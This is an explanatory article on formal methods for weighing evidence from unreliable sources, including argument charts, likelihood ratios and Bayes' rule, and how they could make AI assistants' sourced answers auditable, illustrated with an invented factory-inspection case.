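# Formal methods for weighing evidence from unreliable sources, and their use in AI systems

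## The problem and the basic ideas

Formal methods for weighing evidence are explicit procedures for reasoning from documents, statements and physical traces that may be mistaken, dishonest or forged. Lawyers, statisticians and forensic scientists developed most of them for trials, where witnesses contradict one another and each side has a stake in the outcome. The best known are the argument chart, which diagrams every step from the evidence to the conclusion; the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an item of evidence favours one account over a rival; and the Bayesian network, which graphs uncertain statements and gives a table of probabilities for each. People who build AI systems now have reason to take an interest in these methods, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write more of it) answer questions from web pages of very uneven quality,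 and it is often hard to tell how they got from the pages to the answer.

In an invented case, someone asks an AI assistant whether a factory passed its safety inspection. The assistant finds four documents: a PDF certificate with the result "passed", a company press release announcing the pass, a news article copied from the press release, and a statement by a former inspector that the factory failed. It replies that the factory passed, mentions that a former inspector disputes this, and puts a link after each point.

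That reply may well be right, but a reader cannot see how the assistant reached it from the four documents. The assistant may have counted three documents against one, although the article adds nothing to the press release. It may have relied on the certificate because certificates usually settle such questions, and ignored the chance that somebody edited the PDF or planted it for an assistant to find. Or it may have had a good reason for every step, and the reply would look the same in each case.

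Such an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes it, a search component fetches documents relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them, often with citations.

### What a citation shows

A reader can open a cited page to look for the claim, but sometimes it isn't there. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries Google places above its search results into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of them, and another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could retrieve. The credibility of the cited site made little difference. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that an automated checker found support for only 47.1% of the statements it could score. Both studies examined the same Google product, so much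 of the gap may come from the choice of questions and how strict each checker was.

A claim can also match its citation when the model never used the cited page. Van Dort and Heuss call such a citation correct but unfaithful: the model produces the answer from its training and attaches a document that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a small change to an uncited passage can move a citation to it. They had a model answer questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, left the supporting passage in place, and asked again. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia material, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims; on a fourth set, from other web pages, it moved for about 3%. In one case the model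 correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* but, after the change, cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon as the source. The model was small, and the leading systems may do better.

Even if every link in the factory reply is both correct and faithful, the reader still cannot see how the sources were weighed. The reply might cite the press release accurately but omit that the company is reporting on itself. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate check for such omissions, because testing whether the page supports the claim cannot catch them.

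Asking the assistant to explain itself is of limited help. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, observe that AI forecasting systems list what they found, balance it in prose and then attach a probability, without calculating the probability from the prose. The prose can also be inconsistent with the number. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models four conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, one of which had a margin of error far too narrow for its sample size. Models nearly always identified the flaw when they reviewed that estimate alone. In one run with all four sources, the model's written reasoning described the margin as suspicious but still gave the source "significant weight". The model's final estimate was 52–55%, close to the flawed figure of 49% and far from the other sources' figures of about 82%.

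### Reports and events

A hypothesis, or proposition, is a statement whose truth is in question. It always has at least one rival; for example, "the factory failed" is a rival to "the factory passed." An item of evidence is something a person can observe, such as the PDF file or the text of the former inspector's statement, and is distinct from the event it reports.

Lawyers use the word "evidence" both for testimony and for the facts it reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates this with an expert who testifies to a fingerprint match and then turns out to have lied. The testimony stays in the court's record, but if nothing else places the accused in the room, lawyers would also say that there is no evidence that the accused was there.

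The assistant has only a file. For the file to show that the factory passed, an inspector must have visited this factory and not another, recorded the result honestly and issued the certificate, and nobody may have altered it since. Any of these steps can be doubted. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, argues that all probabilistic reasoning from evidence, except in contrived cases, depends on chains of such steps, and that the chains are often long.

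Schum, who studied the structure of such reasoning for decades, took from legal scholarship the idea that evidence has three credentials: relevance, credibility and probative force. *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* pairs relevance with the question "so what?" and credibility with "can we believe the information obtained?" Probative force is how strongly the evidence points towards a hypothesis.

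An item of evidence is relevant if it bears on the hypotheses at all. American federal courts ask whether it has any "tendency to make a fact more or less probable". The legal scholar Richard Lempert expressed this test as a ratio between the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is not. On his reading, evidence is relevant if the ratio is anything other than 1 to 1. Suppose the culprit left type A blood at the scene, and the accused has type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. The blood at the scene is certain to be type A if the accused is guilty, and has a probability of one half of being type A if not, so the ratio is 2 to 1 and the evidence is relevant.

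The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this view with an example from another legal scholar, Ronald Allen, in which the accused drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says the trip was to commit a murder, and the defence says it was to visit the accused's mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its ratio is 1 to 1, yet courts admit such facts. Defenders of the ratio reply that courts also admit facts that merely help people follow the rest of the evidence. This reply seems fair. In the factory case, the fact that an inspection took place favours neither a pass nor a fail, but nobody could make sense of the dispute without it.

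A report's credibility is how far someone can rely on it as a sign that the reported event happened. Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025), in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, separate the argument for an item's credibility from the argument for its relevance, and say that people often overlook the difference. A report can have either quality without the other, as when an honest witness with good eyesight reports something irrelevant, or a habitual liar reports something that would decide the case if it were true.

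In the factory example, the difficulty is almost entirely about credibility. The certificate and the former inspector's statement contradict each other about a single event, and the question is about that same event. If the question were whether the factory is safe to work in, relevance would also be a difficulty, because a factory can pass an inspection and still be dangerous.

The usual measure of probative force is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The evidence has to be the report, not the event it describes. If the report is a certificate file saying that a factory passed, the ratio compares the probability that such a file would turn up if the factory had passed with the probability that it would turn up if the factory had failed. Treating the pass itself as the evidence assumes from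 the start that the file is genuine.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, connects the likelihood ratio to what a person should believe. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so that with two possibilities a probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

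or in symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₀ and an item of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_0 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_0)}$$

where P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, work through a standard puzzle. Someone has committed a murder on an isolated island, where 101 inhabitants remain. The culprit left a trace with a characteristic that 4 people in 1,000 share. The police arrest an islander at random, who turns out to have the characteristic. With no other evidence, the prior odds on guilt are 1 to 100. A guilty islander would match for certain and an innocent one with probability 0.004, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.004, or 250. The posterior odds are 1/100 × 250 = 2.5,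 a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

Counting the people who match gives the same answer. Among the 100 other islanders we would expect 0.4 further matches, so the suspect is one of about 1.4 people who fit, and the probability of guilt is 1/1.4, or 0.71 again. A prosecutor might instead tell the court that an innocent person would match only 0.4% of the time, so the suspect is 99.6% certain to be guilty. This common error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It treats the probability of a match given innocence as the probability of innocence given a match, and ignores the prior odds.

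The prior is also the part reasonable people disagree about most. Mortera and Dawid point out that it may vary between jurors, which is why courts often have forensic experts state only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to whoever decides the case.

When there are several items of evidence, the posterior odds after one become the prior odds for the next, but the probabilities for each new item must take into account the items already considered. For example, a reporter who copies press releases without checking them would have written the same news article from this press release whether the factory passed or failed. Once the press release has been counted, the article's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the article should barely change anyone's estimate.

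### What makes an analysis auditable

Two people who disagree about the factory may differ over the prior, over how easily someone could forge the certificate, or over the former inspector's motives. To use Bayes' rule, they must write down each judgement as a separate number, so they can see where they disagree, although the rule can't settle which number is right.

An analysis is auditable if its author has recorded it so that another person can see each input, repeat the step from inputs to conclusion, and challenge either. The assistant's reply shows only some of its inputs. The reader can open the four linked documents, but the reply doesn't record the judgements about them, which are also inputs. Cao and colleagues built a forecasting system that records such judgements. A language model writes down a starting probability and a single multiplier for each further factor, and ordinary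 arithmetic produces the forecast. A critic who thinks one multiplier is too high can change it and recalculate the forecast.

Writers on AI governance use "auditability" more broadly. In *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), it covers all the technical and organisational features of a system that allow it to be audited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves, and requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. This use of the term mostly concerns conduct, such as who sent an email and whether anyone approved it.

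In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log contains. This result applies directly to evidence. If the assistant's record has no entry on whether it compared the certificate with the inspectorate's own files, a reviewer cannot tell from the record whether it did.

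An auditable analysis can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues concede that a record containing a mistaken judgement could pass every structural test their checker applies. But the judgement is written down, so someone who knows more about certificates or inspectors can find the mistake.

### Where the methods came from

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore published the first charts of legal reasoning in 1913 to help lawyers organise a mass of evidence before trial. By Schum's account, hardly anyone paid attention until the early 1970s. Law teachers such as Terence Anderson and William Twining, whose textbook *Analysis of Evidence* appeared in 1991, revived the method, mainly in the 1980s. Laplace and Poisson had applied probability to legal questions long before Wigmore, but the subject was then neglected. Mortera and Dawid credit its modern return to the Collins case, a California robbery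 prosecution of the 1960s that depended on eyewitness identification. DNA profiling later gave forensic statisticians a steady supply of evidence with measurable likelihood ratios. Bayesian networks came from artificial intelligence, where Judea Pearl and others worked out in the 1980s how to compute with many uncertain variables at once. In 1996 Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane combined these methods in a study of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921. They charted 395 items of evidence and analysed parts of the chart with likelihood ratios and Bayesian networks. By their count, 231 of the items bore only on the strength of other evidence.

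## Stating the question and charting the argument

An analyst who wants to chart a body of evidence, as Kadane and Schum did for Sacco and Vanzetti, has to begin by deciding what the chart should establish. The standard procedure comes from the 2005 edition of *Analysis of Evidence*, which Anderson and Twining wrote with Schum. Roberts and Aitken, in *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a guide for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, give its seven steps:

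1. Clarify the standpoint.
2. Formulate the ultimate proposition.
3. Formulate the penultimate propositions, which together establish the ultimate one.
4. Specify the principal theories of the case.
5. Record the data.
6. Produce the chart and its key list.
7. Refine and complete the analysis.

Analysts rarely work through the list in order. While drawing the chart, they often notice a new theory and then have to reread the documents with it in mind.

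### Deciding what to prove

The standpoint covers who the analyst is, what stage the inquiry has reached, what information is available and what the analysis is for. A detective early in an investigation wants leads, while an appeal judge has a nearly fixed body of evidence and asks whether the conviction is safe. Roberts and Aitken advise beginners to take the position of a historian, who asks only what happened and can ignore the rules about what a court may hear. The assistant in the factory example is in a similar position. It can search for more documents, but it can't call the former inspector as a witness.

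The ultimate proposition, which Wigmore called the *ultimate probandum*, is the statement that the whole chart argues for or against. Its exact wording matters. "A murdered V" differs from "the evidence proves that A murdered V", and both differ from "the jury properly convicted A". If A truthfully confessed under torture and the court excludes the confession, A may be a murderer whom the jury ought to acquit. Roberts and Aitken warn that analysts easily swap one such proposition for another partway through an analysis. In the factory case, the ultimate proposition is "the factory passed its safety inspection". An analyst could easily slip from that to "there is a certificate", which nobody disputes, or to "the factory is safe", which none of the four documents settles.

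Murder has four penultimate propositions: V is dead, A caused V's death, A killed V intentionally, and A had no lawful justification or excuse. All four are necessary, and together they are sufficient. Schum calls this a luxury, because the law supplies the list and he knew of no other field with an equivalent. For the factory, the analyst has to write the list, and two propositions are enough: the inspectorate inspected the factory, and it recorded the result as a pass.

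A theory of the case is a short argument for a conclusion about the case as a whole, such as "A murdered V at home by stabbing him with a breadknife". Without one, the analyst has too many combinations of evidence to examine. Roberts and Aitken quote Schum's calculation that fifty items can form about 10¹⁵ combinations of two or more. A theory narrows the search to the items that would matter if it were true. Anderson, Schum and Twining advise lawyers to work out the opponent's strongest theory as well as their own. In their chapter *The chart method* (2009), they say a single chart should hold the most cogent argument on each side.

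One theory of the factory case is that the inspectorate passed the factory and issued the certificate, and the company then publicised the result. The strongest rival theory is that the factory failed and somebody forged or edited the certificate. A third possibility is that the factory failed one inspection and passed another, so that everyone is telling the truth. The example assumes a single inspection, but in a real case this possibility would be a good reason to revise the ultimate proposition to include a date.

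### The key list and the chart

The key list numbers every proposition in the argument. The chart has one symbol for each number and an arrow for each inference. Wigmore's system had twenty-two symbols just for judgements of strength, whereas Roberts and Aitken use about ten symbols in all. In their version a circle stands for an inferred proposition and a square for a witness's testimony. *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool* (Leclerc, Vergès and Vial, 2022) adapts the method for French judges and uses squares for evidence of every kind, as the factory chart below does.

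A line of argument is unsupported unless it ends, at the bottom of the chart, in one of the four kinds of foundation that Roberts and Aitken allow. An infinity sign marks evidence that the court hears or sees for itself, and a paragraph sign marks a fact that it accepts without proof. G marks a generalisation, and A marks an assumption that nobody has verified.

A generalisation is a rule of thumb about how the world usually works, and it justifies the step from one entry to the next. Suppose someone asks B the time, and B looks down and replies "half-past one". Roberts and Aitken's chart uses eleven propositions to get from that reply to the conclusion that it was half-past one. Among other things, B must have believed the reply, must be able to tell the time, and must have had a watch that was right. One generalisation in the chart is that people who look at their wrist when asked the time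 are almost certainly consulting a watch. This was less reliable when people carried pocket watches, and may become less reliable again now that they carry phones, so it is worth writing down even though it seems obvious.

A first key list for the factory might look like this:

1. The factory passed its safety inspection. (ultimate proposition)
2. The inspectorate inspected the factory. (penultimate)
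3. The inspectorate recorded the result as a pass. (penultimate)
4. There is a PDF certificate with the result "passed". (evidence)
5. Official certificates are usually genuine. (G)
6. The company announced the pass in a press release. (evidence)
7. Companies rarely announce a pass that they did not get. (G)
8. A news outlet published an article copied from the press release. (evidence)
9. A former inspector has stated that the factory failed. (evidence)
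10. The former inspector knew the result of this inspection. (A)

Entry 1 is at the top of the chart, with arrows running up to it from entries 2 and 3. The certificate, the press release and the former inspector's statement all support entry 2, since a factory can only pass or fail an inspection that took place. The dispute is therefore about entry 3. The certificate supports it with the help of the generalisation in entry 5, and the press release does so with the help of entry 7. The article has an arrow only to entry 6, because it merely confirms that the company made the announcement, so the three documents in favour of a pass provide only two lines of support. The former inspector's statement, together with the assumption in entry 10, is on a horizontal line to the side of entry 3, where Roberts and Aitken put opposing arguments.

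Roberts and Aitken suggest checking a chart by reading it upwards with "and therefore" and downwards with "because". Read upwards, the certificate's line goes: there is a PDF certificate with the result "passed", official certificates are usually genuine, and therefore the inspectorate recorded a pass. But the generalisation is about official certificates, and entry 4 establishes only that there is a file that looks like one. The argument needs another entry between 4 and 3:

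11. The PDF is the document that the inspectorate issued.

The only direct support for entry 11 in the four documents is the look of the PDF itself. Once the analyst has written the entry down, it is fairly clear what to search for next, such as a public register of inspection results or a serial number that the inspectorate can confirm. Entry 11 also combines two claims that could be false separately, that the inspectorate issued a certificate to this factory and that nobody has altered it since. Roberts and Aitken recommend splitting such compound propositions.

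### Answering an item of evidence

Wigmore distinguished three ways an opponent can answer a claim. In an explanation, the opponent accepts the fact but gives it an innocent interpretation, as in "I did stab him, but in self-defence." In a denial, the opponent says the claim is false. With a rival fact, the opponent introduces a new fact that supports a different account, as when a person accused of a shooting says they have never owned a gun.

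Someone who doubts the factory's certificate could explain it (the inspectorate issued it through a clerical error), deny it (the inspectorate never issued it) or produce a rival fact (the inspectorate's register records a fail). Each answer calls for a different check. The former inspector denies entry 3, but anyone who believes that denial still has to explain where the certificate PDF came from.

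An opponent can also use ancillary evidence to attack the link between an item and what it supports. Schum calls evidence directly relevant if a chain of reasoning leads from it to a penultimate proposition. Ancillary evidence bears on the strength of a link in another item's chain. At the Sacco and Vanzetti trial, Pelser, a shoe-factory worker, testified that he had seen Sacco at the scene from a window. His co-worker Constantino testified that several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench when the shooting started. Pelser's position has no bearing by itself on who fired the shots, but he could not have watched the street from under a workbench. On the chart, Constantino's testimony points at the arrow leading up from Pelser's testimony.

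Schum thinks it would be a mistake to drop the distinction and connect all the evidence in one network, even if that might seem simpler. Arguing from some of the ancillary items all the way to Sacco's guilt would take "a prodigious imagination". Also, nobody has statistics on events that happened once, so what we know about a witness is the main basis for judging how far to trust the testimony. Evidence that the former inspector left the job before the factory's inspection would be ancillary too. It would not be evidence that the factory passed, but it would undermine entry 10 and so weaken the denial.

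### The Sacco and Vanzetti chart

Kadane and Schum worked from more than 2,200 pages of trial transcript and from later literature on the case. They charted 226 items from the trial and 169 from later. They took the standpoint of the prosecutors, who had to prove that somebody killed the payroll guard Alessandro Berardelli, that the killing happened during a robbery of the payroll, and that Sacco, with Vanzetti's help, intentionally fired the shots. The defence contested only the last. Kadane and Schum built chains of reasoning from the 164 directly relevant items, then looked for the link that each ancillary item bore on. The chart has 28 sectors, each covering a single issue or line of argument.

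One sector deals with whether Sacco was at the scene during the shooting, and has only seven directly relevant items of evidence. Pelser identified Sacco, while another prosecution witness, Wade, would say only that a man at the scene looked like him. Four defence witnesses from across the street testified that the gunman was not Sacco. A fifth defence witness, Frantello, had seen two men leaning on a fence five minutes earlier and testified that neither was Sacco. The rest of the sector is ancillary evidence about the credibility of these witnesses.

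The chart has separate entries for "Sacco was at the scene" and "someone who looked like Sacco was at the scene", and Wade's testimony supports only the second, weaker claim. Inferring from it that Sacco was there is a further step, which depends on how likely it is that another man of similar appearance was present. A summary might easily omit this distinction and present Pelser and Wade as two people who identified Sacco.

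After all this work Schum still considered the two men's guilt doubtful.

### Objections to charting

The most common complaint about formal methods is how much labour they require. Leclerc and colleagues taught their simplified method to fifteen French magistrates, using the complete files of two real cases. They found that even a simple case could produce a list of more than 100 items, and concluded that judges could not work this way routinely. In 2019, French judges received 607,000 criminal cases that had not gone through negotiation with a prosecutor.

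Roberts and Aitken reply that nobody has to chart a whole case. Twenty or thirty propositions about a disputed part can be enough for real progress, whereas a reasonably full analysis takes 250 to 300. They add that most law graduates learn the basics in ten or twelve hours of teaching. This seems a good answer for a lawyer preparing one difficult argument. It helps a judge less, because judges have to decide the whole case and may not know in advance which part deserves a chart.

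The magistrates did benefit from the charting. In one file, police suspected a hotel chambermaid of stealing a watch worth €30,000. She said she had gone back into the guest's room to close a window, which investigators estimated would take 25 seconds. According to a police summary of the corridor camera footage, she was in the room for two minutes, but a detailed log of the same footage suggested 18 seconds, which made her account plausible. Leclerc and colleagues credit the charting with establishing that the log should outweigh the summary. They had no comparison group, though, and a careful reader might have noticed the discrepancy without a chart.

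Courts have hardly used the method in the century since Wigmore published it. Leclerc and colleagues know of no sign that judges ever relied on his charts. Twining estimates that at least 1,500 people have completed university courses in charting, most of whom went into legal practice, but no systematic study has examined whether they use it at work. Roberts and Aitken attribute some of the neglect to Wigmore's forbidding symbols and the initial effort of learning the method. If they are right, the neglect is better evidence that charting takes effort than that it has little value, and software that could produce a decent first draft would reduce that effort.

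Charts also differ from one analyst to the next, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes charting will make reasoning objective. Peter Tillers, a legal scholar, and Schum wrote that a science of proof is "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". Roberts and Aitken quote this with approval, taking it to mean that a chart lays out one person's reasoning and can be no better than that person's skill and information. They think a chart is most useful to the person who drew it.

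The other French file shows what this can lead to. A man had been stabbed at home and named his neighbour as the attacker. The researchers' chart had six main facts for the prosecution and three for the defence, two of which they had marked as doubtful. A third of the magistrates still thought the evidence insufficient, and the real appeal court had acquitted the neighbour. Some magistrates accused the researchers of choosing facts that favoured the prosecution. They also objected to the entry "the defendant may have been present", and one said that he was either present or not.

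A defender of charting could say that the method worked as it should, because the magistrates could point to the choice and the wording that they disputed, which they could not have done with an unexplained verdict. Leclerc and colleagues, however, think the problem makes charts hard to use when several judges have to compare their views. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) reports that people who diagrammed the arguments in judgments agreed well on the role of each statement, but less well on unstated intermediate conclusions and on which statement directly supported which. They agreed more often that there was some path from one statement to another, so two charts can differ in many of their arrows and still follow roughly the same line of argument.

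In the stabbing case, the police never found the knife and never followed up a neighbour's report of someone leaving in a green car. Several magistrates thought the failure to follow up the report should count in the defendant's favour. Leclerc and colleagues say their chart had no place for either gap, because every fact on it has to come from evidence in the file. This may be a fault of their version more than of charting in general. Schum counts missing evidence as a form of evidence, and an analyst could presumably add "nobody traced the green car" as an ancillary item bearing on the thoroughness of the investigation.

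A chart also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Wigmore tried to include this, with marks for strong, weak and doubtful inferences, and the French version keeps a few of them. Roberts and Aitken advise leaving the marks out, because they record only the charter's impressions and people may treat them as settled once they are written down. Counting arrows doesn't measure strength either, since one reliable eyewitness will often outweigh five dubious alibi statements. In the factory case, the chart shows two lines of support for a pass and one denial, but not which side is stronger. Working that out takes another method, such as a likelihood ratio for each item or an argument graph that a computer evaluates by a fixed rule.

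### Charts drafted by language models

A language model that could draft the key list and the arrows would save much of the labour. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simplified Wigmore chart. A model receives the description of a criminal case and must produce the facts to be proved, the sentences of evidence supporting each fact, and the generalisations that connect them. The dataset has 453 Chinese cases with 14,578 pieces of evidence. A language model drafted each reference chart, and law students corrected it.

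The models did badly at linking evidence to facts. Shen and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of a model's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. The best model without extra tools scored 13.9 out of 100. The researchers' own agent, a small OpenAI model with tools for looking up legal knowledge and checking its work, scored 16.5. It found 41% of the links in the reference charts, but only about 10% of the links it drew were in them. All the models tended to link evidence to a fact whether or not the fact followed from it, so someone has to find and delete the false links.

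These scores probably understate what models can do now. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Shen and colleagues also graded the facts and generalisations by how many words they shared with the reference, so a model lost marks for putting a correct statement in different words. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests that require a model to select exactly the same stretch of text as the reference, where small deviations lower the score sharply. But the benchmark may have been too easy in another respect, because its cases come from published judgments, in which a judge has already put the facts in order. The factory assistant has to start from raw documents that conflict.

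More recent work reports encouraging results on parts of the task, though none of it repeats the benchmark with current models. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a study in which well-prompted models clearly beat an older type of classifier at labelling the relations between statements. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) used a model to draft trees of the issues in court judgments and then review each draft for common mistakes, but the 300 test cases were still corrected by hand.

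Models can also propose unstated steps. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gave a model a premise and a claim and asked for one to three missing premises to connect them. It used the same method to generate premises that contradicted the claim or left it unsupported. A model might therefore supply entry 11, that the PDF is the document the inspectorate issued, but it could just as easily supply the opposite, and neither sentence would be evidence about the PDF.

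Two systems from late 2026 keep such proposals apart from what somebody has established. *JusticeAxis* (2026) describes an agent that works through a graph of the elements of an offence and marks each one as open, found or unestablished. The agent may assert only what a tool's output or an attributed fact supports, so gaps in the evidence show up as unestablished elements. In *GroundWork* (2026), a model gathers evidence around a claim and a person marks each ground as confirmed or questioned. In its worked example, a fictional Air Force lawyer is defending against claims over the Sutherland Springs shooting. When she sets aside the inspector general's report to see how the argument would stand without it, half of the supporting evidence disappears. If the press release were set aside in the same way on the factory chart, the news article would have nothing left to support.

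## Measuring one item of evidence with a likelihood ratio

To find out how strong each line on the factory chart is, an analyst can work out a likelihood ratio for one item of evidence at a time. Forensic scientists do this for DNA, broken glass, shoe marks and much else, and their procedure has five steps:

1. Fix two propositions that cannot both be true.
2. Choose the level at which to state them.
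3. Assign the probability of the finding if each proposition is true.
4. Divide one probability by the other.
5. Report the ratio, with the propositions and the basis for the probabilities.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for experts in England and Wales, covers each step in detail.

In a criminal case the propositions usually come from the prosecution and the defence. If a suspect makes no comment, the expert may propose a stand-in for the defence account, provided they state its source in the report and offer to revisit the result. The Regulator warns that a bare denial, such as "he did not do it", tends to make the ratio as large as possible. The choice of rival also matters in the factory case. A certificate marked "passed" would be surprising if the factory had merely failed, but not if it had failed and the company had forged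 the certificate, so against that second rival the ratio is close to 1. There is still reason to doubt the second rival, because it is more elaborate and so has a lower prior probability.

An expert who has only one proposition can't measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio. The Regulator tells experts in that position not to write that their findings are "consistent with" the proposition, because the findings may be equally consistent with something else.

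### Levels of proposition

Suppose police find fragments of glass on a suspect's coat after a burglary. A source-level proposition is that the fragments came from the broken window. An activity-level proposition is that the suspect broke the window, and an offence-level proposition is that the suspect committed the burglary. DNA work adds a sub-source level, which concerns whose DNA is present, not whether it came from blood, saliva or something else.

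A likelihood ratio can be large at one level and small at the next. Glass that closely matches a broken window may be strong evidence that the fragments came from that window but weak evidence that the person wearing the coat broke it, because a bystander standing next to the window could have similar fragments on their coat. The Regulator prefers experts to address activities when they have enough information and leaves proof of the offence to the court.

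In the factory case, the corresponding propositions are that the PDF came from the inspectorate (source), that the inspectorate inspected the factory and passed it (activity), and that the company complied with safety law (offence). The assistant is asked an activity-level question. A perfect match between the PDF's layout and the inspectorate's template would be source-level evidence, and the analyst would need a further step to conclude that the factory passed.

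Under the Regulator's guidance, experts list the possible findings and assign probabilities to them before they examine anything. This makes it harder to adjust the probabilities to suit the result. It can also save work. If every possible finding would have a ratio of about 1, the test can't help, and the expert should tell the client so. The probabilities should come from published data where possible. Otherwise experts may use unpublished data or their own experience, but they have to say which.

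### The transposed conditional

People who read a likelihood ratio often commit the prosecutor's fallacy from the island murder, also known as the transposed conditional. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, give an example with a ratio that sounds overwhelming. An expert compares a bullet or cartridge case with a gun and reports a ratio of 10,000 in favour of that gun. But the police found the gun by searching a list of 100,000, each equally likely to be the right one. The prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds are

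$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = \frac{1}{10}$$

which is a probability of about 0.09. As on the island, the reason is the other matches, since around ten of the wrong guns on the list would be expected to fit too.

The correct statement is "these marks are 10,000 times more probable if this gun fired the shot than if another gun did", and the fallacious one is "it is 10,000 times more probable that this gun fired the shot than that another did". The two are easy to confuse, and the Regulator supplies a paragraph for experts to put in their reports, explaining that the ratio does not show which proposition is more likely to be true. In a University of Twente interview, the forensic scientist Charles Berger credits this point to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who in 1906 criticised an expert for concluding who had written a document from the writing alone.

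Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, suggest adding a small table of priors and posteriors. In their example, a signature on a contract is ten times more probable if an unknown person signed than if Mr Jones did. A court that had put the probability of an unknown signer at 0.1 should now put it at about 0.5. A starting probability of 0.5 should rise to about 0.9, and one of 0.9 to about 0.99. With the table, the court can see how the starting probability affects the result without the expert having to choose one.

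### The factory example at face value

Suppose an analyst takes the four factory documents as they come and assigns these probabilities:

| Item of evidence | Probability if the factory passed | Probability if it failed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF certificate | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
| Press release | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| News article | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Former inspector's statement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/8 |

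A ratio below 1 favours the second proposition, so the former inspector's statement is eight times more probable if the factory failed. If the analyst starts from even odds and treats the items as independent, the posterior odds are

$$1 \times 950 \times 3 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 1{,}069$$

The probability that the factory passed is 1,069/1,070, or about 0.999.

Independence here means conditional independence. Once we know whether the factory passed, learning that one document exists does not change the probability of the others. The copied article plainly fails this condition. The Regulator warns experts that combining findings as if they were independent can count the same thing twice. In this case the mistake barely changes the probability, which is 0.997 without the article (odds of about 356).

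The certificate accounts for nearly all of the result. The likelihood ratios of the other three items multiply to 9/8, which alone would give a probability of 0.53. So the 0.999 depends mostly on the 0.001 chance that such a certificate would turn up if the factory had failed. Later steps of the analysis test that figure by allowing first for error, lies and tampering, and then for the connections between the documents.

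### Reporting the ratio

How precisely an expert should report a ratio depends on where the probabilities came from. When there is enough good, relevant data, the Regulator wants two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more and one for smaller ratios. When the data are limited but another expert can inspect them, the report should give only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", along with a verbal equivalent. When the probabilities come from experience alone, the expert should use only words and say that other experts may well disagree. If an expert combines these sources, the report should follow the rule for the least precise one.

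The words come from a verbal scale, which assigns a phrase to each range of ratios. Marquis and colleagues, most of whom work in forensic science at the University of Lausanne, proposed a scale that differs somewhat from the Regulator's:

| Likelihood ratio | Regulator: the observations are … if A rather than B were true | Marquis and colleagues: support for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | no more probable | none at exactly 1, otherwise weak or limited |
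| 3 to 10 | slightly more probable | weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | more probable | moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | much more probable | strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | very much more probable | very strong |
| Above 10,000 | (no phrase) | extremely strong |

The Regulator's lowest phrase is hard to defend if taken literally. An observation with a ratio of 2.5 is more probable under A, and three such independent observations would have a combined ratio of nearly 16. Presumably the Regulator thinks that experts working from limited data can't distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from a ratio of 1, which is often true.

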